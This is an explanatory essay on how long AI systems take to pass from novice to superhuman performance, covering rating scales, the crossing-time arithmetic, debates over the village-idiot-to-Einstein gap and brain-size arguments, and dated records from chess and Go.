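# How Long AI Takes to Pass Through the Human Range of Ability

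## What it means to pass through the human range

On most skills, people range from novices to a handful of world-class performers, and AI systems that ended up better than everyone have usually spent some time in between. Estimates of how much time vary widely. Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman chess, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress. On some recent tests of science questions, the climb seems to have taken only a few years. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI, now saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), meaning that scores get so close to the ceiling that the test stops separating one system from another. But saturating a test isn't the same as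 beating the best person at it, and the estimates differ partly because they use different starting and ending points.

How long AI takes to pass through the human range affects how much warning people get between useful AI and AI better than any expert. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) describes this as the time between AI as competent as a minimum-wage worker and AI as competent as an AI researcher. If that takes decades, employers and governments have time to prepare for superhuman systems, but if it takes a year, they will probably still be adjusting to the useful systems when the superhuman ones arrive.

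The *human range* on a skill is the span of performance from a novice to the best living person. Its *width* is the size of that span on a stated scale, such as rating points. *Crossing time* is the number of calendar years from when the best AI system first reaches novice level to when it first passes the best human. Crossing time depends on how fast AI improves as well as on the width, so a narrow range does not by itself imply a quick crossing.

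### Levels and scales

Four levels mark points in the range. A novice knows the rules or instructions but has almost no training. An ordinary practitioner performs near the middle of the people who do the activity regularly, an expert performs at a professional standard, and the best in the world is a single person. For chess, AI Impacts puts a beginner at a rating of about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200, all round numbers from Wikipedia. It gives the highest human rating on record as 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014.

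These are Elo ratings, numbers computed from wins and losses, and the difference between two of them predicts who beats whom. In the form that Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, use, a player with rating $R$ who meets an opponent with rating $R_{\text{opp}}$ has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. An 800-rated beginner against Carlsen at his peak could expect roughly one point in 160,000 games, a figure nobody should take literally, but it conveys how wide the human range in chess is. Only differences carry meaning, and only within one pool of players. A 2000 on a chess website and a 2000 in tournament play can describe quite different strengths.

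Percentiles are easier to understand but also easier to misuse. A percentile gives the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it changes when the group does. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, became known for scoring at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a re-analysis that put the model at the 69th percentile overall and at the 48th among people who pass. The same answers can therefore be rated as expert-level or as typical of an ordinary practitioner, depending on the comparison group.

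Percentiles also compress differences at the top of the range, while standard deviations (SDs), a unit of spread, do not. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives the example of a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The median person ranks about 1,000,000th. One SD above the median is the 84th percentile, or rank 300,000; two is the 98th, or rank 50,000; three is the 99.9th, or rank 2,700; four is rank 63; and five is just past the best person in the field. The steps from three to five SDs, which separate a very good professional from the best alive, therefore cover only a tenth of a percentile point.

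Scales designed for people can have uneven steps too. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), the top ranks in the board game Go seem to be closer in strength than the lower ones, so a three-rank gap may be a smaller difference in strength near the top than near the bottom.

Many skills have no rating system, so AI is compared with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. That sample is sensible for comparing AI with people in general, but a system that beats its average may still be far below an expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological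 knowledge, requires developers to state how many people set a baseline and what their qualifications were, and warns that small samples make baselines noisy.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how noisy human scores can be. The solver must find the single best move in each puzzle. Epoch AI gave five players 20 puzzles each. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50%, one rated 1700 solved 47%, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. With so few puzzles, chance can move a 75% score by nearly 20 points either way. An AI system that scored 60% would beat the five players' average (57%) and three of the individual players but lose to the other two, so whether it had "passed humans" would depend on the comparison used.

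### From width to years

With width and speed in the same units, the basic relation is just division:

$$\text{crossing time} = \frac{\text{width}}{\text{average rate of improvement}}$$

In a hypothetical board game with its own Elo scale, an untrained adult plays at 600, an ordinary club player at 1200, a working professional at 1800 and the best living player at 2600, so the human range is 2,000 points wide. If the best programs gain 50 points a year, they cross it in 40 years. If they gain 200 a year, they cross it in 10. A long crossing can therefore mean a wide range or slow progress, and the number of years alone is not enough to tell which.

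The rate of improvement can change. Suppose the programs gain 25 points a year until they reach 1600, and 200 a year from then on. The first 1,000 points take 40 years and the second 1,000 take five. The crossing time is 45 years, but a professional would see programs go from well below her own level to better than anyone alive within the last five. A forecaster who fitted a line through the first 40 years would badly underestimate how fast that happened.

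Crossing time doesn't depend on the scale, as long as the scale keeps everyone in the same order. Measuring the invented game in SDs or percentiles changes both the width of the human range and the rate of progress, but the programs still reach novice level and pass the champion in the same years as before. The scale does affect how steady the progress looks. A system that starts at the median of Redwood Research's profession of 2 million and gains half an SD a year would reach the 84th percentile after two years and the 99.9th after six. It would take another four years to match the best person, and on a percentile chart its progress over those years would seem to have almost stopped. Anyone who extrapolates a trend has to decide on which scale progress is steady, and the human range doesn't determine which.

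### Where the count starts and stops

In the invented game, where programs gain 50 points a year, the number of years also depends on where the count starts and ends. Some people will want to start at the level of a working professional, because that is when a program begins to matter commercially. Others will want to stop at the first win against the champion, because that makes the news. That win is likely to come before the program is as strong as the champion. A program at 2400 is 200 points behind, but its expected score is about 0.24 a game, and if draws are rare it will probably win at least one game in a match of six.

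| The count starts at | The count stops at | Points to cover | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adult (600) | Higher rating than any human (2600) | 2,000 | 40 |
| Untrained adult (600) | First win against the champion (2400) | 1,800 | 36 |
| Working professional (1800) | Higher rating than any human (2600) | 800 | 16 |
| Working professional (1800) | First win against the champion (2400) | 600 | 12 |

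The longest estimate is more than three times the shortest, even though both are based on the same programs and people. Most of the difference comes from where the lower end of the range is set, because so much of the range lies below professional level.

Real chess shows both effects. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts points out that winning that match does not imply that Deep Blue had the higher rating. AI Impacts instead uses 2006 as the end date, when the program Rybka reached 2902 against 2851 for the top human. Counting from 1957, that gives 49 years rather than 40. The choice of start date also matters. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a yearly list of computer ratings that begins in 1984, with a machine at 1631, and puts programs past human level by 2005. Counting from the first entry on the list would give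 21 years, but a machine rated 1631 is already better than AI Impacts' average player.

The lower end of the range also tends to be less well documented. AI Impacts took its 1957 rating from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec and could not find his sources. For poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, which makes it hard to say when they passed a weak amateur. Its 18-year figure for the limit hold 'em variant therefore covers only the span from "better than average" to superhuman. The top end can also move, since strong players now study with computers. AI Impacts suspects that the human record in chess is higher than it would have been without them.

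A bare list of durations is therefore misleading. AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years for the video game StarCraft, but that count stops at a high professional level. Its three years for ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, runs from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's. Either figure needs a note saying so if it is listed beside the 49 years for chess. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which AI takes two years to go from the median employee of an AI company to its best few research scientists. It roughly estimates that gap as 3 standard deviations within a wider field of 2 million people, from 1.5 above the median to 4.5. This leaves out everyone from novices to fairly strong professionals. The two years therefore suit Redwood Research's question, which was what happens once AI can do AI research, but would be a poor estimate of the time needed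 to cross the full human range.

### Which machine sets the date

Under the definition above, the date of a crossing depends on the best AI system of any kind, just as the human side of the comparison uses the best person of any background. If the question is whether machines can outdo people at chess, it hardly matters that a machine can do nothing else. Chess engines therefore count, even though Kolasani and colleagues describe them as tailored to chess and unable to generalise.

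General-purpose models, which are each used for many skills, can reach human levels at very different dates from specialised programs. In 2025, the best rating that Kolasani and colleagues found for a language model playing a chess engine was about 758, for OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting. They anchored the rating to the website Chess.com and call it slightly above average there, but on AI Impacts' anchors it would fall just short of a beginner. In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had newer models play 32 games each against engines of known strength. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, on a scale anchored to another site, Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 5% against that grandmaster. The two studies used different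 player pools and set-ups, so the difference between their ratings is not a reliable measure of improvement. Still, this evidence suggests that general-purpose models were only around beginner level in chess in 2025, nearly seventy years after specialised programs reached that level. By October 2026 they had passed through a good part of the human range but not beyond it, while specialised programs had been superhuman for twenty years.

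Which date to use depends on the question. The date for any kind of machine shows whether people still hold the record. The date for general-purpose AI is more useful to someone worried about a single system that becomes better than experts at many things in quick succession, but it is harder to define. A general-purpose model that is allowed to use a chess engine can immediately play as well as the engine. Some systems are also hard to classify. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small language model to a chess network, and the resulting program, which also explains its moves in English, got a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's. Its knowledge of the board comes largely from the chess network, so it would be generous to credit that rating to general-purpose AI.

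## Is the gap between an ordinary person and a genius small? Arguments from brains and biology

Human brains are very much alike, and some people take this as a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly on every skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument popular with a diagram of a line that runs from mouse to chimpanzee to "village idiot" to Einstein. The village idiot and Einstein stand almost on top of each other. With its usually unstated third step written in, the argument runs like this:

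1. Every healthy human brain has the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences between one person and another are minor.
2. So the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same brain design, while the design of a chimpanzee's or a mouse's brain is much further from either.
3. The work it takes to improve an AI system from one level to another grows with the distance between the corresponding brain designs.
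4. So once AI reaches the village idiot's level, little work remains before it passes Einstein.

The last two steps turn a claim about brains into a forecast about AI. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, which reproduces the diagram, notes that arguments of this type only sometimes include such a forecast. Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, illustrates the forecast with hypothetical dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, most people would expect it to reach the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could reach Einstein's level a day after it reached the average person's.

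It isn't obvious what the line in the diagram measures. Yudkowsky says that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right. A reader pointed out that the line could measure either the effort of designing a mind or what that mind can accomplish. The reader thought that people are obviously much closer to each other than to chimpanzees in design effort, but less obviously so in accomplishments. Yudkowsky agreed, though he doubted that the two pictures would differ much. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, in many fields and with little computation. A chess program does this in only one field, so its slow improvement isn't necessarily evidence against his claim.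 But he concedes that the quantity in his definition doesn't correspond very directly to most of what history records, which makes the claim hard to test.

He argued that the gap between people feels so large because schools and employers sort people by modest differences and then give them very different training. Their abilities as adults therefore differ more than their brains do. In his example, if a virus killed enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of ability by one standard deviation, the next generation would still have physicists, and some of them would be people who in our world would have managed a McDonald's.

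The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports, Bostrom suggests that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. This is a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, and it could be true even if AI took fifty years to get to him. Bostrom's forecast rests on a simple ratio:

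$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In these terms, the argument from brains is that recalcitrance is low between the village idiot and Einstein. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate rise to superintelligence deserved serious attention, but he did not rule out a slow one.

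Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares now argue mainly from a comparison with chimpanzees. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion to their book on superintelligence, they point out that human and chimpanzee brains look very similar inside, and differ mainly in that ours are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. They compare this to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it produces slightly more. They say AI might have similar thresholds, but admit that nobody knows how close those are. They think a sudden takeoff is likely, but their main claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on it.

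This is a better argument for expecting surprises in general than for expecting AI to cross the human range quickly. A threshold between chimpanzees and humans lies below the human range, so it is little evidence of how long AI will take to go from novice to champion, unless AI meets another threshold inside the range. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares cite 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for GPT-2 and an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, four years later. That is about five quadruplings, and they say AI has still not got "all the way".

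### How widely people differ

AI Impacts disputes the diagram by looking at what people can do. On most tasks, human performance extends down to complete or near-complete failure. Some people in comas fail at almost everything, and AI Impacts' impression is that other people fall at every level between them and the world champion, even on a task as easy as recognising a cat. Performance also varies widely within groups whose members are mostly above average. Shockley (1957) found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100.

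Human bodies also vary, although they share a design. According to AI Impacts, the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. Height can vary by a factor of about four, and commonly varies by 1.5.

The tenfold figures are weaker evidence than they look. A zero on the Putnam mostly shows that the questions were hard. AI Impacts itself is unsure how common such large ratios are, and whether they come from general ability or from learning and other skills. A large difference in output can also come from small differences in ability. Suppose a research paper takes eight steps, and one scientist is a third better than another at each. If these advantages multiply, the better scientist's output is about ten times the other's, since $(4/3)^8 \approx 10$.

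A much smaller figure goes back to the psychologist David Wechsler (1935). He looked at abilities with an absolute scale, where zero means none and twice the number means twice as much, and included physical ones such as running. Surprisingly often, the best of 1,000 people was only two or three times as good as the worst. The best and worst of 1,000 lie roughly three standard deviations on either side of the mean, so for a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a twofold ratio gives

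$$\frac{m + 3s}{m - 3s} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{m}{9}$$

and a threefold ratio gives $s = m/6$. The best of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, and so only 1.7 to 2.1 times as good as the average person. Bell curves are unreliable that far out, but the calculation shows how little room Wechsler's ratios leave for a genius who is ten times better at any one basic ability.

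Whether this twofold range supports Yudkowsky depends on what we compare it with. It is tiny if a mouse scores a hundredth of the human average, but large if a mouse scores half. Abilities with absolute units also tend to be simple ones, such as remembering a string of digits, and computers have long been far ahead on these. It's much less clear what being twice as good at physics would mean.

Other writers think the median performer is much closer to a novice than to the best. One put the gap in chess ability between Magnus Carlsen and the median person at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a dull one. Some examples offered for this view are circular. The median person can't invent general relativity or solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but people single out those feats because almost nobody can manage them. The median person would fail at them no matter how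 narrow the human range was.

Chess ratings allow a rough check. On AI Impacts' figures, the average player is 700 points above a beginner and 1,382 below Carlsen's peak, or about twice as far from the top as from the bottom. If we instead use odds, meaning expected points won for each point lost, the upper gap is about fifty times the lower one, since a lead of 700 rating points corresponds to odds of about 56 to 1 and a lead of 1,382 to about 2,850 to 1. The result also depends on whether we take the median of chess players, who have practised, or of all people. The median human hardly plays and would sit near the beginner, with almost the whole range above.

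Since crossing time doesn't depend on the scale, choosing between these ratios can't tell us how long AI will take.

### Good and bad copies of one design

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, challenges the third step, the inference from similar brains to easy progress. She argues that the cleverest people need not have better-designed brains and may just have better copies of the same design.

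Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow one may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because almost all of the design work for a fast car has already been done. Getting from the first car that crawls to a rocket car takes more like two centuries, so someone building a first car from scratch would be wrong to expect it to match the rocket cars soon after it can crawl. A more extreme case is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI outperformed dead people long ago, but nobody took that as a sign that it would soon outperform living people.

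Harmful mutations are the most likely way for brains to end up as worse copies. Each generation brings new ones, and natural selection removes some of the old. If each child has on average $U$ new harmful mutations that affect the brain, and selection removes a fraction $s$ of those in circulation every generation, the number per person settles where gains equal losses:

$$n = \frac{U}{s}$$

With invented values of $U = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, the average person carries 100 such mutations. If they fall at random, the number has a standard deviation of about 10, so nearly everyone carries between 70 and 130. How much people differ in intelligence depends on how much damage each mutation does. The calculation doesn't include the difficulty of designing a better brain, so human intelligence would vary whether improvements were easy or hard to design. Grace allows an exception if the harm from a typical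 mutation closely tracks the difficulty of designing a slightly cleverer human.

This undermines the inference from similar brains to a short crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be long. AI Impacts concludes that human variation is very little evidence about AI progress in either direction, at least until researchers know more about where the variation comes from. For example, if people who spend more energy on thinking turned out to be much cleverer, that would suggest that larger AI systems will be much cleverer too.

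The analogy also doesn't settle which sort of car an AI system resembles. Grace's two centuries are the right comparison if a program performs badly because its design is primitive, but if the design is good and the program has one serious bug, its engineers might take it from poor to excellent in an afternoon.

### Alexander's explanations for the slow record

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's records, in which chess and Go programs took decades to go from mediocre to world-class play. He then looked for an explanation of how human brains could be so similar and the programs still improve so slowly.

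Harmful mutations were one possible explanation, but he thought they explained only why people differ, not how those differences could be anywhere near as large as the gap between a mouse and an average person. Grace's car analogy suggests a partial reply. A rocket car with a broken tank can be slower than a bicycle, so damage can make copies of a good design differ in performance as much as that design differs from a much simpler one.

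His next idea was that brains are built for particular purposes, which don't include chess. He imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does only a couple of operations a second no matter how powerful the computer is. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and strong players may be able to use more of the brain's underlying hardware. This would explain why bad players are so bad, and why most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads while a few prodigies can multiply ten-digit ones.

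If he is right, people should differ less at things the brain evolved to do, and AI should cross those ranges faster. Alexander thought driving was a counterexample, because it relies on seeing and moving, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Arithmetic also fits the idea poorly, because people vary enormously at it and machines still crossed the range quickly. Grace lists it among the few clear cases that took years rather than decades.

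Another possibility is that AI is never really at a human level, but is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and averages out somewhere in between. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or with animals on the road. Long after Deep Blue's victory, people were still better at some parts of chess, and a human and a computer together could beat either alone. Alexander accepted all this but was surprised that the average fell inside the human range so often.

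A reader of the essay gave the good answer that we only hold contests between people and machines when both have a chance of winning. We don't hold them between people and spreadsheets, for example. Skills with long records of such contests are therefore likely to be ones where machines passed through the human range slowly, so a list of them will make the crossing look slower than it is across all skills.

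Alexander's favorite explanation is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and that humans are so far beyond other animals that even small defects produce wide differences in ability among them. On an invented "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and keeps gaining four points a year, it needs another 7.5 years to match the village idiot and a further 37.5 years to match Einstein. The village idiot is still well ahead of any chimpanzee, but most of AI's progress happens within the human range.

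He looked for support in brain measurements and found only a little. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what one would expect for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Chimpanzees are closer to mice if one looks at the differences between these figures, but closer to humans if one looks at the ratios. Among 46 American men of European descent, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and the biggest chimpanzee brain was 500. The smallest human brain in the sample was therefore 450 cubic centimetres smaller than the biggest and 550 larger than the chimpanzee's. He took this as a very weak hint that the village idiot might be as far from Einstein as from a chimpanzee. But brain size predicts intelligence only loosely, so the man with the smallest brain was probably not the least intelligent in the sample.

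Even if the human range is wide, AI could cross it quickly. Alexander points out that if evolution made humans so much cleverer than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. The estimate of a long climb on the zoological scale is based on AI gaining the same number of points every year. The climb would be much shorter if progress sped up after the basic design was in place.

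Another reader thought that progress in chess was slow because of how the early programs worked. They searched through possible sequences of moves. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes about 30 times the computation, or nearly five doublings, unless the program can discard bad moves early. Strong human players instead recognise patterns and ignore most moves. A program that learned to do the same might pass through the human range much faster.

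### Brain size and chess hardware

Grace tried to quantify that possibility. Chess programs of the time gained 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware. Her very rough estimate for people was about 300 points per doubling of brain size. At those rates, the programs would need 33 to 67 doublings to cross a range of 2,000 points, and a system that scaled as brains do would need about seven. If hardware doubled every two years and nothing else improved, the programs would take 67 to 133 years and the brain-like system about 13.

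Nobody has doubled a human brain to see what happens to its chess, so she put the 300 together from differences between people:

- The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10% of the average. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is therefore $\ln 2 / \ln 1.1 \approx 7$ standard deviations.
- Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence, so 7 standard deviations of size go with a little over 2 of intelligence.
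- One standard deviation in chess skill is about 300 Elo points, which she gets by dividing a range of 2,000 points by 7.
- If each standard deviation of intelligence brings half a standard deviation of chess skill, 2 of them bring about 300 points.

For the last step she had an estimate from the book *Genius in Chess*, which she calls unjustified, and her own assumption that intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess performance. Both correlations make a large difference. Without rounding along the way, her inputs give 350 points, and the other rows here use invented values to show how far the result moves:

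| Correlation of brain size with intelligence | Chess SDs per SD of intelligence | Elo points per doubling of brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 350 |
| 0.33 | 0.71 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 210 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 105 |

A statistician would probably read "half of the variation" as the second row does, since half of the variance implies a correlation of 0.71. Even the lowest result is above the 60 points for chess programs, but the calculation assumes that a pattern among ordinary brains holds for one seven standard deviations larger than average, and that the extra size causes the extra intelligence. People with fewer harmful mutations might have brains that are both slightly larger and better in other ways, in which case making a brain bigger would raise intelligence much less. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suggested that growing complexity might limit any intelligence,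 and that this could be why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having larger brains than ours.

Doubling a computer's hardware is also different from doubling a brain. A faster computer gives the same chess program more time to search, while a person with a larger brain has had it since childhood and has learned with it. The comparison is a reason to take seriously that an AI which works more like a brain could cross the human range faster than chess programs did, and Grace presents it as no more than that. The figure of 300 is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

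### Talent and training

A reader of Grace's post raised a different problem with using chess at all. Strong players are both talented and highly trained, and their ratings don't separate talent from training. The range of general intelligence could be narrow while the range of chess ratings is wide, because the best players have practised so much more. The reader compared this to giving a general language model extra training on questions about British history. Its score could rise so much that AI developers might need twenty years to match it with better general models alone, but those twenty years wouldn't measure the range of general ability. Competitive games may be especially misleading, because people tend to choose games that reward practice.

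Literacy shows how large the effect of training can be. A thousand years ago the median person couldn't write or do arithmetic, and schooling changed that without changing the brain's design. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently from narrow skills because training affects it less.

Someone predicting when AI will outplay the best human at chess has no reason to subtract the champion's practice, which the human range as defined here includes. The objection is stronger against using chess to predict how long a general-purpose model will take to go from an ordinary person's general ability to a genius's. For that prediction, it would be more useful to compare people with different talent but the same training.

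One approach is to measure how fast people learn something new. In a 1960s experiment, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. The children were slightly closer to the best humans than to the monkeys in number of trials, with a difference of 622 rather than 710. They were much closer to the monkeys by ratio, because the monkeys needed about twice as many trials as the children, and the children needed more than five times as many as the best group. This is a single old experiment on one simple task, and young children are a poor stand-in for adults of low ability.

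## Records from games

Games offer the best dates for when AI entered and left the human range, because programs have played board games against people since the 1950s and serious players have ratings or ranks. Alexander's doubts about Yudkowsky's diagram came from these records. That debate used round numbers, but the records have gaps, and in most games the date of entry is little better than a guess.

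### Chess

The usual starting point for chess is a program by Alex Bernstein and his colleagues, the first that could play a complete game. A figure in Moravec's book *Robot* (1998) shows computer chess rising from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, which Moravec calls forty years of progress. AI Impacts identifies the 800 with Bernstein's program and dates it to 1957, while Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, says Bernstein was working on it in 1958. Counting from 1957, it was 40 years until Deep Blue's win in 1997 and 49 years until 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 beat Kasparov's record of 2851.

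The later date is better. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6 against Kasparov, which is a lead of 58 points by the Elo formula. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, the same formula would put him 58 points ahead. Moravec's own figure for Deep Blue, a little over 2700, is more than 100 points below Kasparov's record. Rybka's 2902 is above that record and above the 2882 that Carlsen reached eight years later.

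The start of the crossing is much less certain, because nobody knows where Moravec's figure of 800 came from. Another graph, published by Stephen Coles in Dr. Dobb's in 2002, shows a machine rated over 1000 in about 1950, which is hard to believe if the first complete program came seven years later. AI Impacts chose Moravec's figure because he seemed more reliable, and because a later start gives a shorter crossing, which avoids exaggerating the width of the human range. Atari Archives' *A Brief History* says many early programs played "bumbling but legal chess", which sounds like a beginner's level but doesn't give a rating.

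The evidence improves in 1967, when Richard Greenblatt, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered his chess program MacHack VI in human tournaments. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who has built game-playing programs, recounts for ChessBase that it beat a player rated 1500 and that Greenblatt believed its official American rating was 1523. A program at that level is well past the beginner stage, so programs must have entered the human range earlier. Even without Moravec's figure of 800, the crossing therefore took more than 30 years if it ended with Deep Blue and more than 39 if it ended with Rybka.

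Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* reports that in 1988 Hans Berliner's HiTech became the first machine with a recognised rating above 2400. This gives a rough rate of improvement from MacHack to HiTech and another from HiTech to Rybka.

| From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (Bernstein's program, 1957) | 1523 (MacHack, 1967) | 723 | 72 |
| 1523 (MacHack, 1967) | 2400 (HiTech, 1988) | 877 | 42 |
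| 2400 (HiTech, 1988) | 2902 (Rybka, 2006) | 502 | 28 |
| 2902 (Rybka, 2006) | 3558 (best program, 2020) | 656 | 47 |

These ratings come from American, international and Swedish lists, so small differences in speed mean little. Still, there is no sign that progress sped up near the top. In the early 1980s, two programs, Belle and Cray Blitz, got provisional ratings above 2200, AI Impacts' figure for a professional. Programs then took more than twenty years to cover the last third of the range and pass every human player, which was nearly half of the whole crossing time.

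Even so, people working on chess machines could not tell how soon one would beat the world champion. Regan quotes two forecasts from 1990, when the best machine had a rating of about 2550. Berliner and his colleagues concluded that searching more moves ahead, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The team behind the rival machine Deep Thought expected a deeper search to reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue, which grew out of Deep Thought, beat Kasparov in 1997 at a strength between the two forecasts.

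### Computer ratings and human ratings

The 2006 comparison takes Kasparov's rating of 2851 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and Rybka's 2902 from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which mostly plays programs against each other. The two lists rate separate pools of players, so the 51-point gap could in principle be meaningless.

Chess programmers argued for years about whether computer ratings were comparable to human ones. In *Re: Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?* (Laight, 1999), the programmer Robert Hyatt objected that if monkeys played chess only against other monkeys, some of them could easily have ratings over 2800. Laight replied with the Swedish association's explanation that it had set the level of its list using the results of several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments. But the association admitted that such games became harder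 to arrange as programs got better. The link between the computer and human scales was therefore weakest when programs were passing the best people.

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the association lowered its list by a total of about 180 points between 1985 and 1989, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. All the corrections were downward, and the last was twice Rybka's lead.

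An error of that size would change the date only slightly. The best rating on the Swedish list rose by about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020. If the list was still 100 points too high in 2006, Rybka's true rating was 2802, and programs needed only about one more year to pass 2851.

Matches against people provide a check that doesn't depend on the list. According to Regan's table of results, top programs scored 9 out of 18 points against the world champions Vladimir Kramnik and Garry Kasparov in 2002 and 2003. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. The programs were level with the best human players in 2002–03 and clearly ahead by 2005–06.

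Regan also rated both sides by the quality of their moves, regardless of the results. He used a strong engine to judge each move, and thousands of human games to estimate how large players' errors tend to be at a given rating. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 in 1997, give or take 190 points, and Kasparov at 2585, give or take 260. Deep Fritz played at 3055, give or take 140, in its drawn match with Kramnik in 2002, the first match against a world champion in which the program's whole error range lies above 2851. The method rewards moves that resemble the judging engine's, so it may overrate computers. Regan concludes that the early estimates of computers' ratings were basically right, though his earliest match dates from 1978 and has a margin of error of almost 500 points.

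On this evidence, chess programs left the human range between about 2002 and 2007. The 49-year figure could be off by four or five years because of uncertainty about when they left the range, and by up to ten because of uncertainty about when they entered it, but the crossing certainly took decades.

### Go

A beginner at Go starts at about 30 kyu and works towards 1 kyu. The next rank up is 1 dan, and strong amateurs reach about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate ladder from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, the difference in rank is roughly the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs on the board before the game begins to make it even. For example, a 5-kyu player starts with four stones against a 1-kyu player.

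AI Impacts estimates that Go programs took more than thirty years to cross the human range, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The early programs had no ranks because they did not enter human tournaments, so the estimates of their strength are informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by contributors to a Go wiki. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing took at most 49 years.

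The evidence for when AI passed the top of the human range is stronger. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence by themselves, so AI Impacts also considers the next version, which came out in October and beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of 363 points. If the May version would have beaten Ke Jie in even 11% of games, the October version was at least his equal. The lead may overstate the October version's strength against humans, because a program can be especially good at beating its own predecessors, but the May version's three wins leave a large margin for error.

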